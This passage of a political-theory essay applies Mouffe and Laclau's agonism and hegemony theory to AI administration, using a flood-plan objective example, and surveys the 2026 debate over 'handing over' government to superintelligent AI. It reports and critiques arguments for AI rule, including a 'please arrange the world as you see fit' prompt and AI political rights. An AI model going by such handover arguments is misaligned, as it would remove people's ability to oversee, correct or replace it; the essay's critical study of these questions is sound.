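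Mouffe could reply that understanding a dispute is different from accepting the other party to it. When the drivers and the cyclists were enemies, they already knew which street they were fighting about, but they lacked a shared commitment to certain principles and procedures. This reply preserves the adversary–enemy distinction, but it does not explain how enemies acquire the commitment, beyond saying that they come to identify with it. *Understanding democratic conflicts* (2024) compares Mouffe's theory with sociological work on conflict and finds a wider neglect of the mechanisms involved.

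In *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, Knops (2012) defends an objection to Mouffe that he first made in 2007. He says that she contradicts herself when she argues that a rational consensus is impossible, and that her own model depends on agreement about democratic principles and about what counts as oppression. He doubts that people could reach that agreement without exchanging reasons. Knops would keep her warnings about domination and premature agreement, but treat disagreement as one stage in a longer deliberation in which people move towards a less partial consensus.

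Gürsözlü, one of the critics Knops answers, defends Mouffe by pointing out that she regards the consensus on liberal democratic values as itself a hegemony. She never said that it excluded nobody, so she can rely on it without contradiction. This reply removes much of the inconsistency, but it also means that democrats can defeat someone who rejects democracy without being able to show him that he is mistaken. Mouffe seems content with that. Fives, another critic Knops discusses, shares Ebeling's worry about how she can then judge between political systems.

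Dryzek (2005), in *Deliberative democracy in divided societies*, agrees with Mouffe that divided societies need to turn antagonism into agonism, but doubts that her method would do it. He argues that people who bring their core identities into the contest will not hold those identities loosely enough to change how they see their enemies. He also rejects the idea that deliberation must be dispassionate. In his view, testimony, rhetoric, gossip and jokes can all contribute, provided they coerce nobody, prompt reflection, and connect particular experiences to a general principle.

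Mouffe can answer that no identity has a fixed core, so people can always rebuild theirs. But one of her own examples supports Dryzek. In the 2017 French elections, the left-wing party La France Insoumise won in some strongholds of the far-right Front National. Mouffe credits activists who took the time to talk to residents and helped them understand that neoliberalism, not immigration, was causing their problems. Even if those conversations were passionate, the activists seem to have persuaded residents with reasons.

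Dryzek and Mouffe still differ over power. Dryzek would have groups engage with each other in a public sphere only loosely connected to the state, which lowers the stakes and may make it easier to listen. Mouffe thinks dissenters need a chance to govern, which they will not get from a conversation the state can ignore.

The critics are right that enemies who become adversaries must understand each other and will usually have to talk, but that doesn't mean they need the same reasons for accepting each other. The drivers might tolerate the cyclists because their church teaches them to, and the cyclists might tolerate the drivers because they expect to lose the next vote. The cyclists' kind of tolerance is fragile because it may end as soon as they are sure of winning, so Mouffe has good reason to demand allegiance to principles as well.

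### Whether agonism can have institutions

Agonists have written little about how to build the institutions they need. Lowndes and Paxton cite the political theorist Ed Wingenbach, who calls Mouffe's and Connolly's proposals "frustratingly shallow". Lowndes and Paxton suspect that this gap stems from agonism itself, because setting up an institution puts some questions beyond dispute, at least for a time, and agonists want every question to stay open.

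Lowndes and Paxton consider whether a referendum could put Mouffe's version of agonism into practice, since referendums make people take sides. Voters would also need good information about the other camp's arguments and places to confront each other respectfully. Lowndes and Paxton find both missing from Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and cite a Home Office report that hate crimes rose by 41% in the following month. The case is awkward for Mouffe, because voters had a real alternative and the dissenters won. A clear choice and a real chance of winning may therefore not be enough to turn enemies into adversaries. Unlike an election, the referendum also set no date for the losers to try again.

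A citizens' assembly might also turn enemies into adversaries. In 2004, British Columbia had 161 citizens study electoral reform, deliberate and then vote. Lowndes and Paxton would give more room to personal and emotional accounts and less to experts. They would also have such an assembly openly acknowledge whose voices it had left out. They are adapting a format that deliberative democrats already use, so agonists and deliberative democrats may be closer in practice than in theory.

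Lowndes and Paxton then ask whether people can make existing institutions more agonistic. They draw on "critical institutionalism", whose proponents hold that an institution lasts only as long as people keep enacting it, and that people constantly reinterpret its rules and sometimes break them. If they are right, institutions are less rigid than agonists fear. Lowndes and Paxton conclude that institutional design should be a continuing, collective process that suits its context, is open to challenge and is always provisional.

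Some rules, however, have to be harder to change than others, to protect the losing side. A minority has little reason to trust a majority that can cancel the next election as easily as it changes a parking charge. Automation could also reduce the openness that Lowndes and Paxton describe, much of which comes from people interpreting rules as they apply them. Software that applied a rule identically every time would remove that discretion, so its designers would have to make room for dissent deliberately.

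### What a regime must offer its opponents

Mouffe's conditions, together with the objections to them, suggest a checklist for any regime, whether people or an AI system run it. Its opponents count as adversaries only if:

- Those in charge present the regime's aims as one interpretation of liberty and equality, and do not dismiss the others as irrational.
- Opponents may organise around a rejected aim without first having to prove that they are reasonable.
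- Citizens can choose between programmes with different aims, including different objectives for any automated system.
- Opponents can win and then carry out their programme.
- Losers know when they can next try to reverse the decision, and the winners cannot easily take that chance away.
- Anyone who excludes a group as an enemy of democracy must give reasons, cannot decide alone and has to reconsider the exclusion later.

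## How hegemony theory describes an AI administrator's objective

People who run a regime can present its aims as one interpretation among several only if they remember having chosen them. In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy*, Laclau and Mouffe (1985) theorize how one group's choices come to stand for everybody's and how people then forget that anyone chose. They were writing about class and socialism, but much of what they describe also happens when engineers write an objective function.

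Suppose a river keeps flooding a town and an AI administrator has to choose between two plans. Plan X puts a reservoir in the valley upstream, costs €40 million and displaces 200 households. Plan Y builds barriers around the town, costs €60 million and displaces nobody. Both protect the town equally well. The administrator picks the plan with the lower score on

cost + w × displaced households

where w is the amount of money that counts as much as displacing one household. Plan X scores €40 million + 200w and plan Y scores €60 million, so they tie when w is €100,000. Below that figure the administrator builds the reservoir, and above it the barriers.

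### Articulation and nodal points

Laclau and Mouffe use the word *articulation* for any practice that changes what things are by connecting them. They call the resulting organised whole a *discourse*, which contains objects and institutions as well as words. In an example they borrow from Wittgenstein, a builder calls out "slab" and his assistant brings one, and the slab is as much a part of the activity as the word.

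They don't deny that things exist outside thought. An earthquake happens whatever anyone believes, but people may see it as a natural phenomenon or as the wrath of God. The river in the example also rises whatever people believe, but they can blame the flood on bad luck, on developers who built on the flood plain, or on farmers who drained the marshes upstream. Each account suggests that somebody different should pay. Engineers who write an objective containing only construction costs and displaced households leave out these accounts and the question of who should pay. They also change what a family in the valley is for the purposes of government, by making it one of 200 interchangeable units.

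Meanings never settle completely, because people can always connect things differently, but nobody could communicate if meanings never settled at all. Laclau and Mouffe think people hold meanings in place with *nodal points*, privileged terms that give other terms their meaning. One example is "Man". Reformers since the eighteenth century have made many social practices more humane in the name of Man, while imperialists made colonial rule look acceptable by equating the rights of Man with European values. In the flood dispute, if the nodal point is "protection", the valley is a suitable site for the reservoir and its residents are people to compensate, whereas if the nodal point is "home", building the reservoir means evicting them.

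Laclau and Mouffe also reject the idea that groups have objective interests that an expert could infer from their position in society. They think political movements help to create the interests they claim to represent. The people in the valley may never have thought of themselves as one group until somebody proposed to flood it, so a system that had studied their earlier behaviour would not have found an interest in keeping the valley together. The claim is too strong if it covers every interest, because people want to avoid drowning even without a political movement. It is more plausible as a claim about how people rank such interests against each other, which is what w represents.

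### Equivalence, difference and hegemony

Laclau and Mouffe distinguish two ways of relating political demands. Under the first, the *logic of equivalence*, different things come to mean the same because they are on the same side of a divide. In a colonised country, the rulers' dress, language, skin colour and customs all come to signify that the rulers are not the colonised people. The extreme case is a millenarian peasant revolt, in which the rebels see everything about the city as evil and attack it indiscriminately.

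Under the *logic of difference*, a government deals with each demand separately. For example, the Victorian prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, who had written novels about a Britain split into a rich nation and a poor one, used the formula "one nation". He absorbed popular demands one at a time, which detached them from the revolutionary movement that had joined them.

An AI administrator could be very good at Disraeli's method of meeting each group's demands separately. If the valley's farmers want land, its tenants want secure housing and its churchgoers want the graves moved with care, the administrator can add a term to its objective for each demand. These concessions can be sincere. Laclau and Mouffe say that the welfare state later extended the same approach, and many people are better off for it. But they think no government could ever absorb every demand. If the administrator turns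 down all three groups in the same month, they may realize that it has refused them all and begin a joint campaign to save the valley.

Hegemony requires opposing forces and an unstable boundary between them, so that each side can still win over people and demands from the other. Laclau and Mouffe say that reorganising a bureaucracy to make it more efficient is a kind of articulation but not hegemony, because nobody opposes it with a rival arrangement. An AI system that schedules repairs to the flood gates is therefore not exercising hegemony just because it optimises something. The theory applies when people would organise the matter differently and are struggling over it.

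### Empty signifiers

The slogan "save the valley" can unite farmers, tenants and churchgoers because it commits them to so little. In *Emancipations*, Laclau (1996) calls such a term an *empty signifier*, which he defines as a signifier without a signified, a word detached from any particular meaning. People use an empty signifier to name something that their community as a whole lacks and that no specific content fully supplies. It differs from a word like "bank", which has a definite meaning in each context, and from a word that is merely vague.

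Laclau takes his main example from Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-German revolutionary. Under the Tsar's repression, workers who went on strike for higher wages were also defying the regime. Other struggles had the same double meaning, so the participants came to see themselves as allies, even though all they shared was an enemy. As more struggles join this chain of allies, their common cause becomes less specific. No separate word exists for everything they are missing, so one of the particular demands has to stand for all of it. Laclau compares that demand to gold, a useful metal that also represents value in general. Which demand takes this role depends on the circumstances, and those of more powerful groups have a better chance.

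"Order" becomes an empty signifier when society has broken down. People then need some order so badly that its content is secondary, and political forces compete to present their own programmes as the order that everyone lacks. Hegemony is Laclau's term for filling the empty signifier in this way. A group that succeeds also loses part of its claim to its own language. If "workers' struggle" comes to mean liberation in general, many other movements will use the phrase, and its connection with the workers will weaken.

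Laclau derives all this from the claim that a system of meanings can have limits only by excluding something as a threat. This argument has the same weakness Norval found in the constitutive outside, since a contrast need not be hostile. But Laclau's account of how politicians use words like "order" is convincing without the derivation.

Laclau also uses the account to criticise Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people should accept whatever order the sovereign imposed because the alternative was chaos. Hobbes saw that order in general differs from the sovereign's particular order, but his social contract permanently merges the two. For Laclau, modern democracy begins when institutions recognise the gap between them, so that different groups can fill it temporarily.

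On Laclau and Mouffe's theory, all human governments impose particular aims in the name of the whole community, so it would be unfair to condemn an AI administrator for doing the same. The relevant difference is that a ruling AI's aims would be treated as the common good permanently, as those of Hobbes's sovereign are.

### Four choices behind the flood plan

Whoever builds the objective has to decide whose losses count, what to measure, how to weigh it and what to treat as a constraint. Changing any of these decisions can reverse the result, even if the river, the plans and the construction costs stay the same.

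| Decision | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts (w = €120,000) | All 200 households: plan Y | Only the 150 that own their homes: plan X |
| What to measure (w = €80,000) | Households only: plan X | Households, plus €5 million for the end of the village as a community: plan Y |
| How to weigh it | w = €90,000: plan X | w = €110,000: plan Y |
| What to fix | Spend no more than €50 million: plan X at any w | Displace nobody without consent: plan Y at any w, if one household refuses |

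Only the third row involves changing w, so a public debate about the value of w would miss most of what the engineers decided. Leaving out the tenants sets a boundary on who counts. Leaving out the village as a community assumes that the loss when 200 families move away is just 200 times the loss when one does, although the school and the shop would close as well. Fixing a spending limit puts the taxpayers' claim beyond any trade-off, and requiring consent does the same for the villagers' claim.

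Suppose some villagers say that their homes have no price. An engineer might answer that they are asking for a high w, and offer to set it at €110,000. Plan Y would win and they would keep their homes, but they would still have grounds to object. If the barriers became €10 million more expensive, the plans would tie at €150,000 instead, and the same formula would flood the valley. The villagers reject the form of the objective, in which some sum of money always outweighs a home.

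More data would not resolve this. House sales show what willing sellers accepted, not what would justify an eviction. Economists can ask people how much compensation they would want, but they commonly classify a refusal to name any sum as a "protest response" and leave it out of the average. The results would then omit the villagers' view.

The engineer could accept the villagers' view by making consent a fixed constraint. The townspeople might then reasonably complain that, if the barriers cost €600 million, one household's refusal could mean spending money that would have built hospitals. Neither the villagers nor the people who put a price on homes are obviously right, but an objective has to follow one view or the other.

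### "Alignment", "human values" and "welfare"

Few people would support an AI administrator because it minimises cost plus w per displaced household. Supporters are more likely to say that it promotes welfare, or that its builders have aligned it with human values. "Welfare" and "human values" would be empty signifiers in Laclau's sense if they united different demands against something and a particular content then stood in for the whole.

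"Alignment" fits the description of an empty signifier quite well. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers use the word for problems ranging from toxic speech and false statements to AI agents that take unauthorised actions. Others use it for the danger that AI could kill most of humanity. Someone worried about racist answers and someone worried about extinction may agree on little except that they oppose "misaligned" AI. Smart and colleagues also quote Kirk and colleagues, who had called alignment an empty signifier and a "rhetorical placeholder".

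Smart and colleagues examined what fills the placeholder. They started from 576 papers that cite four influential works on alignment and closely read 94 that treated values as a central concern. Most did not define values, which led the researchers to add a question about definitions to their scoring scheme. The papers relied heavily on preferences instead, such as records of which of two answers a person liked better. Like Laclau's gold, preferences are thus a particular thing that represents value in general. The researchers were critics of the field from the start and did the scoring themselves, but whether a paper defines its central term is fairly easy to check.

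Their scheme also classifies papers by whether they treat values as reducible to a single scale and whether they treat them as measurable. The flood formula relies on both assumptions. The villagers who refuse to name a price deny at least one of them, so anyone who trained a system on preferences would already have taken a side against those villagers.

A word can have meaning without a stated definition, and "alignment" sometimes does. A researcher who tests whether a model follows its user's instructions is using the word for something specific that the model can fail to do. The danger comes when people move from a specific meaning to the general one. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose models made by the AI company Anthropic to give access to its archives because the company claimed, without independent evaluation, that its training method aligned them with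 human values. *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (Borretti, 2026) describes a vision common among people who build AI, in which they solve alignment and build a superintelligence that takes over the world for our benefit. Once people agree that the system is "aligned", they may see no point in asking whose idea of benefit it would pursue.

Opposing political camps each try to give their own meaning to "human values" and related phrases. Tech Policy Press' *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, used the phrase "human flourishing" 17 times in a conversation with the illiberal legal theorist Adrian Vermeule. Liberal writers on AI ethics had already been calling for human flourishing in much the same words. Laclau would say that the phrase is "floating" between camps, which brings it closer to being empty.

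*How empty is trustworthy AI* applies Laclau's theory to a set of ethics guidelines from the European Commission. It argues that the Commission left "trustworthy AI" open, as an empty signifier, so that industry, ethicists and regulators could all attach their hopes to it. This usefully brought them into a common regulatory framework, but it also subordinated the ethicists' concerns to the interests of industry.

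"Welfare" is the hardest of these terms to classify, because economists give it exact definitions. An official can truthfully say that plan X maximises welfare as the formula defines it. The statement becomes political when he expects the villagers to accept plan X on the grounds that everybody favours welfare.

### How people forget that they chose

Laclau and Mouffe borrow two terms from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. *Sedimentation* happens when people keep using a category or rule but forget how somebody first established it. *Reactivation* makes that original act visible again, so people can see that it might have gone differently. Mouffe says that sedimented practices conceal their political origin and seem to follow from a natural order.

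An objective function could go through this quickly. Suppose a committee argues over whether w should be €60,000 or €150,000, and settles on €90,000 because the treasury will not go higher. Officials copy the figure into a manual and use it for ten years. Engineers then train a new system on the officials' decisions, and it infers that society values a displaced household at about €90,000. The inference correctly describes the record. But anyone who still wants €150,000 now seems to be arguing against the evidence, when she is reopening an argument that one side lost.

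Smart and colleagues describe something similar in AI research. Many researchers adopt the values that come with popular datasets and tests, such as Anthropic's "helpful, honest and harmless" formula, and rarely question them. Researchers are also replacing human judges with AI models, so earlier judgements shape the standards for later ones. Smart and colleagues fear that this will close off other ways of contesting the values in these systems.

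If hegemony theory treats open opposition as evidence that an order is political, and silence as evidence of sedimentation, meaning that people have forgotten the order is political, then nothing could count against the theory. A critic who says that somebody concealed a choice should have to provide evidence of it, such as the committee's minutes, the figures it rejected, or another country that does things differently. If she finds none, the rule may simply be uncontroversial.

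### What a more capable system could settle

Mouffe, in *On the Political, Public Space and the Possibility of a Critical Architecture*, says that political questions require a choice between conflicting alternatives, and that experts cannot resolve them as technical issues. Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, makes a related argument about AI, and claims that no technical progress will overcome it. He argues that algorithms solve problems somebody has already defined, whereas people in politics often disagree about what the problem is. He adds that politics begins where people may have gathered all the data and heard all the experts, and it may still be unclear what they should do. Innerarity accepts that a society could put an AI in charge anyway, but thinks it would decide the central political questions badly.

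Part of Innerarity's case is now dated. He says that algorithms depend on binary categories, struggle with context, and need an enormous number of pictures to recognise a cat when a child needs two. Large language models now interpret ambiguous requests and can suggest that somebody has misdescribed a problem. An AI administrator might well tell the town that its real mistake was to build on the flood plain. But proposing a different definition of the problem does not give the system the authority to impose it. Innerarity's better argument, which does not depend on what machines can do, is that democratic decisions are ultimately legitimate because the people authorised them, not because they are good.

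In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) is more willing to let algorithms govern. He is mainly concerned with social media, search engines and other systems that shape how people deal with one another. He argues that such power can be acceptable if it serves justified ends and those who hold it follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to use it. Finding the best w would meet only the first of these requirements. The villagers could accept the figure and still ask how the administrator arrived at it and who gave it the right to decide.

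Lazar also thinks algorithmic government makes it harder to believe in *justificatory neutrality*, roughly the idea that rulers can justify their power without favouring one view of the good life. The flood plan shows the difficulty, because its objective favours one view of what a home is if it can trade homes for money and another if it cannot.

### The objection to AI government

The full objection has six premises:

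1. An AI administrator needs an objective, and somebody has to decide whose interests it covers, what it measures, how it weighs them and what it holds fixed.
2. Facts and logic do not fully determine these decisions, so people who know the same facts can reasonably make them differently.
3. An objective in force therefore puts one contestable view of the common good into effect and rejects others.
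4. If the administrator's rule rests on the claim that its objective is simply rational, or simply what human values require, then those who reject the objective count as mistaken and not as legitimate adversaries.
5. If they also have no political means of replacing the objective, their conflict with it has no legitimate outlet.
6. Conflict that has no legitimate political outlet tends to persist and to return in more hostile forms.

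An AI administrator of this kind will therefore tend to make political conflict more hostile, even if it governs well by its own standard. The sixth premise is Mouffe's displacement claim.

The second premise holds if nobody can show that a particular objective is the only rational one. The objection does not depend on Mouffe's stronger claim that no order can be absolutely rational.

The fourth and fifth premises fail if officials describe the objective as one political choice among several and let voters replace it. The sixth is a prediction about how people behave, and evidence could refute it. If it is false, the villagers still have a complaint, because it may be wrong to deny people political standing even if they never become violent. But that is a different objection, which the benefits of good government might more easily outweigh.

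### Replies about visibility, trade-offs and uncertainty

A defender of AI government can argue that a written objective is easier to see and revise than ordinary ideology. A minister who cares more about taxpayers than about villagers never has to say by how much. He can tell each group that he took its concerns seriously, and may not know himself how he weighed them. But if w is €90,000, the villagers can read the figure, compare it with the one for another valley, and calculate that €100,000 would save their homes. In Laclau and Mouffe's terms, publishing the formula makes reactivation easier.

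I find no good answer to this as far as written formulas go.

 

Many AI systems, however, have no such formula. Lazar distinguishes algorithms that carry out explicit instructions from those that in effect write their own after learning from data. In the second kind, the value of a home may be spread across billions of parameters, where nobody can look it up. Even a written formula shows only what its designers included. A villager can see that w is too low, but she can't tell from the formula that somebody considered counting the village as a community and decided against it. She also needs some way to change the objective, which a ruler could publish in full and never alter.

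A system could also show people several trade-offs without fixing the weight w. Suppose it finds a plan Z, a smaller reservoir combined with lower barriers, which costs €48 million and displaces 80 households. It can report that X is best if w is below about €67,000, Z if w is between that and €150,000, and Y if w is higher. Reporting this is more honest than giving a single recommendation, and it may reveal a compromise that neither camp had thought of. But somebody still chose to compare the plans by cost and displacement, and somebody has to pick one. If the council picks, the system is an adviser and the objection mostly doesn't apply, but if the system picks, it still needs a value for w.

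Another proposal is to keep the system uncertain about what people value. Suppose it gives a 55% probability to w being €60,000 and a 45% probability to w being €160,000. The expected value is

0.55 × €60,000 + 0.45 × €160,000 = €105,000

and so it chooses the barriers. For this formula, only the average matters, and the person who sets the probabilities has in effect set w. Uncertainty is more useful if it leads the system to ask people before it acts, or to avoid steps that nobody can undo, such as flooding a valley.

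The proposal also treats a disagreement as if it were missing information. Suppose the percentages describe the citizens, 55% of whom favour the lower figure and 45% the higher. Averaging their figures leads to the barriers, while a majority vote between the two leads to the reservoir. Even with a complete record of every citizen's views, the system may have no answer until somebody decides how to combine them. Neither method counts the villagers who refuse to name a figure.

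## The case for handing government to AI

The villagers who refuse to put a price on their homes are not safe under human government either. A council can vote by a majority of one to flood their valley, after a campaign in which both sides misstated the cost. People who want AI to govern usually begin with such comparisons. They only have to show that people would live better under an AI administrator than under the governments they have, not that its objective would be neutral.

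### The state as a service provider

People who regard the state as a *service provider* can easily compare elected governments with AI systems. On this view, a government exists to keep people safe, enforce contracts, build flood defences and pay for schools and hospitals, and citizens should judge it as they judge a water company, by what they get and what it costs them. Elections are useful for sacking a bad provider, but they are a crude tool. One vote almost never changes a result, so voters have little reason to study flood plans, and politicians can make promises that somebody else will have to pay for later. If an AI system did the job better and more fairly, citizens would have no reason on this view to elect ministers, just as passengers have no reason to elect a pilot.

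Much of government works like this. Nearly everyone wants clean water and pensions that arrive on time, and people in badly run states suffer without them. The view fails where citizens disagree about what the service is, as the townspeople and the villagers do, because they then have no agreed measure of quality for comparing providers.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, defended handover in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). According to Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026), Alexander separates two ideas that critics tend to conflate. *Successionism* holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects it. *Handoverism*, which Alexander finds plausible, holds that humans should keep putting their own interests first, but that aligned AI systems in positions of control may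 serve those interests best.

The distinction between handoverists and successionists matters because successionists say things that most people find repellent. The scientist and writer Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that describes humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. A handoverist can condemn that view and still want an AI in charge. Handoverists support AI rule as a means of making people better off, so they should abandon the idea if people turned out to be worse off under it.

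Alexander describes five forms of handover, which Parekh lists in order of increasing AI control: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Teslo reads Alexander as favouring the last. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would prefer to let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit".

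Handing government to an AI is less reckless than it sounds if one grants the premise that the AI would choose the best available arrangement. Any instruction people added would then either leave that choice unchanged or replace it with something no better. Instructions are worth giving only to a ruler whose judgement or motives are in doubt, and Alexander assumes there is no such doubt.

### Better moral judgement

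Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published an argument for handing off that is based more on moral knowledge than on public services. It recommends giving control to AI systems that reflect philosophically. It argues that such systems are more likely than the default course of events to answer important moral questions correctly, or as nearly so as anyone can, which improves the chances of a nearly ideal world. It also argues that they are less likely than humans or unreflective AI systems to make a catastrophic moral error. This second reason has some historical support, since elected legislatures upheld slavery for generations while the people it harmed most had no vote.

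Forethought also answers the worry that handing off would disenfranchise humans. It argues that the default path would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously, once we count digital minds that may come to exist. The argument uses expected numbers, so a 10% chance of a trillion digital minds whose interests mattered would count as 100 billion, about twelve times the present human population. Forethought thinks one of the most promising ways to hand off is to give AI systems basic political rights.

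A reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter identifies a serious problem with letting AI systems vote. States and powerful companies control these systems and can rewrite them completely, which nobody can yet do to a human voter. Their owners could also produce them in huge numbers and take over every institution. The commenter considers resistance to capture the most important property of a political institution, and an electorate that somebody can enlarge by buying computers has very little of it.

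The appeal to moral knowledge also assumes that the disputed questions have answers that reflection can find. Forethought may be right about slavery but wrong about the reservoir. Its proposal also begins with a decision about whether digital minds belong to the people who rule themselves, which Mouffe would call a political decision.

Advocates have said less about daily life after a handover. Teslo found few concrete accounts and considers the most concrete to be *AI 2040*, a proposal by several prominent members of the AI safety community. In *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, people would advise the AI systems on subjects the systems had not yet mastered, possibly including philosophy. People would also show the systems what they value by reacting to proposals and possible futures, and the systems would try to act on "consensus human values".

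Under this arrangement the villagers could often say what they thought, and might get a more patient hearing than any council ever gave them. But they would only supply information, and the system would decide what the consensus was. A commenter on the same post doubts that people could take power back later, even if they kept their parliaments and ministries. Institutions can formally survive while the people in them lose the ability to govern, and giving advice is poor practice for governing.

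### The dispute of November and December 2026

Teslo's essay, published on 11 November, brought the argument to a much wider audience. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found that many people there regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told her it was not his preference, but "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under it, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

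According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. The estimate is an impression from a few weeks of conversations and includes both people who welcome a handover and people who are resigned to one. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats the figure as the share who "support" handover, which overstates the estimate.

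On 25 November the news site Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy and argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. His argument directly answers the service-provider view and, unlike Mouffe's objection, does not depend on predicting how the losers will behave.

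Amodei also distinguished governing a society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. An AI system is clearly completing a task when it designs flood barriers and clearly governing when it decides whose homes to flood. But if officials ask it to "produce the flood plan", it has to decide how much a home is worth, and they may adopt the plan without noticing that it made that decision.

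Some critics did not believe Amodei's denial. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, points to a 2023 company slide, revealed during litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". He also argues that nobody voted to replace people with machines, so a company working to do so cannot be taking a truly democratic approach to AI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and doubts that the slide had full corporate approval. The slide is weak evidence about Amodei, but Lovely's other argument does not depend on it, since a company can sincerely oppose AI government and still build the systems that would make it possible.

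Leaders of rival companies also opposed handover. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports a similar warning from Alexandr Wang of Meta. Amodei dismissed such talk from unnamed rivals as positioning, because all the companies sell systems that automate more and more work. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" came close to conceding this in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He says that opposing handoff in principle is easy, but that organisations that hand more of themselves over to AI have kept winning, whatever their original goals.

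Mowshowitz complains that opponents of handover have no plan. He argues that every alternative he knows of either involves something worse or would soon fail. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, wants humans to stay in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. That would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak has no good way to set or enforce one. The only alternative Mowshowitz considers no more doomed than handover is not building superintelligent AI at all.

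This is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on Mouffe, because she explains what is wrong with a ruler whom nobody can oppose but not how to control a superintelligence. It does not show that AI government would be good, though, and Mowshowitz does not claim that it does. If he is right, the choice is between handing power to a superintelligence and not building one. Those are real alternatives, and parties could fight elections over them. The engineer who could see no other option had stopped treating the matter as a choice, much as Giddens and Beck had done with the contest between left and right.

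The American public appears to oppose handing government to AI. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) describes a Blue Rose Research survey that asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent US adults, about futures that AI companies present as success. She reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. In an AP-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.

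The gap between 68% and 59% suggests that answers depend on how the pollster describes the arrangement, and few respondents can have thought hard about a government that has never existed. People might also change their minds after living under a good one. But the result still matters for Mouffe's objection, because a handover today would probably begin with a majority on the losing side.

### Whether the losers could still win

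That losing side would fare very differently under Alexander's five forms. If an AI system backed the reservoir, the form would affect whether the villagers could organise against it, win, and change the system's goals. The comparison below assumes that the first four forms would work like the institutions they are named after.

*Kemalist AI* recalls Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic in 1923. Turkish generals later saw themselves as guardians of his secular principles, and they overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 before returning power to civilians. An AI in their place would let elected politicians govern and step in only when they broke certain principles. The villagers could form a party, win and cancel the reservoir, so Mouffe's objection barely applies to them, but it does apply to people who reject the principles. In 1998 Turkey's constitutional court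 banned the Islamist Welfare Party, which had come first in the 1995 election. Some of its former members founded another party, won power in 2002 and eventually brought the army under civilian control. This was possible because a government can retire generals and put them on trial. If no government could remove a guardian AI, the people it excluded would have no such way back into politics.

*President Claude* would put an AI system in a chief executive's office. If it had to face a legislature, courts and regular elections, the villagers could campaign for a rival, and the objection would be weak. But the rival would have to be different from the incumbent. If every candidate were an AI system trained to be helpful and harmless, voters might again be choosing between Coca-Cola and Pepsi. An AI president might also campaign so well that its opponents never won, even though they kept all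 their rights. And if the company that trained its successor still chose the successor's objective, voters would not gain control over that objective by dismissing the president.

A *Parliament of Angels* would divide power among several benevolent AI systems. It seems to suit Mouffe better, since one angel could speak for the valley's tenants and another for the taxpayers. But the villagers would have a representative they had not chosen and could not dismiss. When the angels agreed, officials could present the result as the outcome of the kind of ideal discussion Habermas describes, though no human had taken part. If citizens elected the angels on competing programmes, the chamber would be much like an ordinary parliament with cleverer members, and most of the objection would disappear. The commenter on Forethought's newsletter would still worry that conspirators could manipulate all the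 models together.

The *Night Watchman* is named after the libertarian idea of a state that only protects people from force, theft and fraud. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, by an AI alignment researcher, proposes a role of the same name for an artificial superintelligence (ASI) and mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering a very similar idea in 2022. Such a system could have overwhelming power and a narrow job, which may be why it comes so late in Alexander's order.

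In the reservoir dispute, the villagers could organise and win, and the watchman might be their best protection while they did. It could prevent the townspeople from jailing their leaders or cancelling the next election. Mouffe's account requires a guarantee that losers get another chance, and human courts and armies have often failed to provide one. A limited AI could therefore protect pluralism. This is the best reply to Mouffe that advocates of handover have, because the AI would leave the contest itself to people.

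The strength of the reply depends on what the watchman counts as force and theft. It could treat villagers who sit down in front of the bulldozers as protesters or as people using force against the builders. If it enforces existing titles to land, a party that wants to redistribute land could win every election and still be unable to do so. Political movements have fought over these definitions for centuries. Even if it took no position on reservoirs, a watchman that nobody could correct would settle these definitions permanently.

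Under *God*, the AI could take away any means the villagers had of winning. Alexander's defenders can say that a fully aligned AI would know how much people value governing themselves and might let them keep their elections. The villagers might then save the valley, but they would hold elections only with the AI's permission, and they could do nothing if it withdrew that permission.

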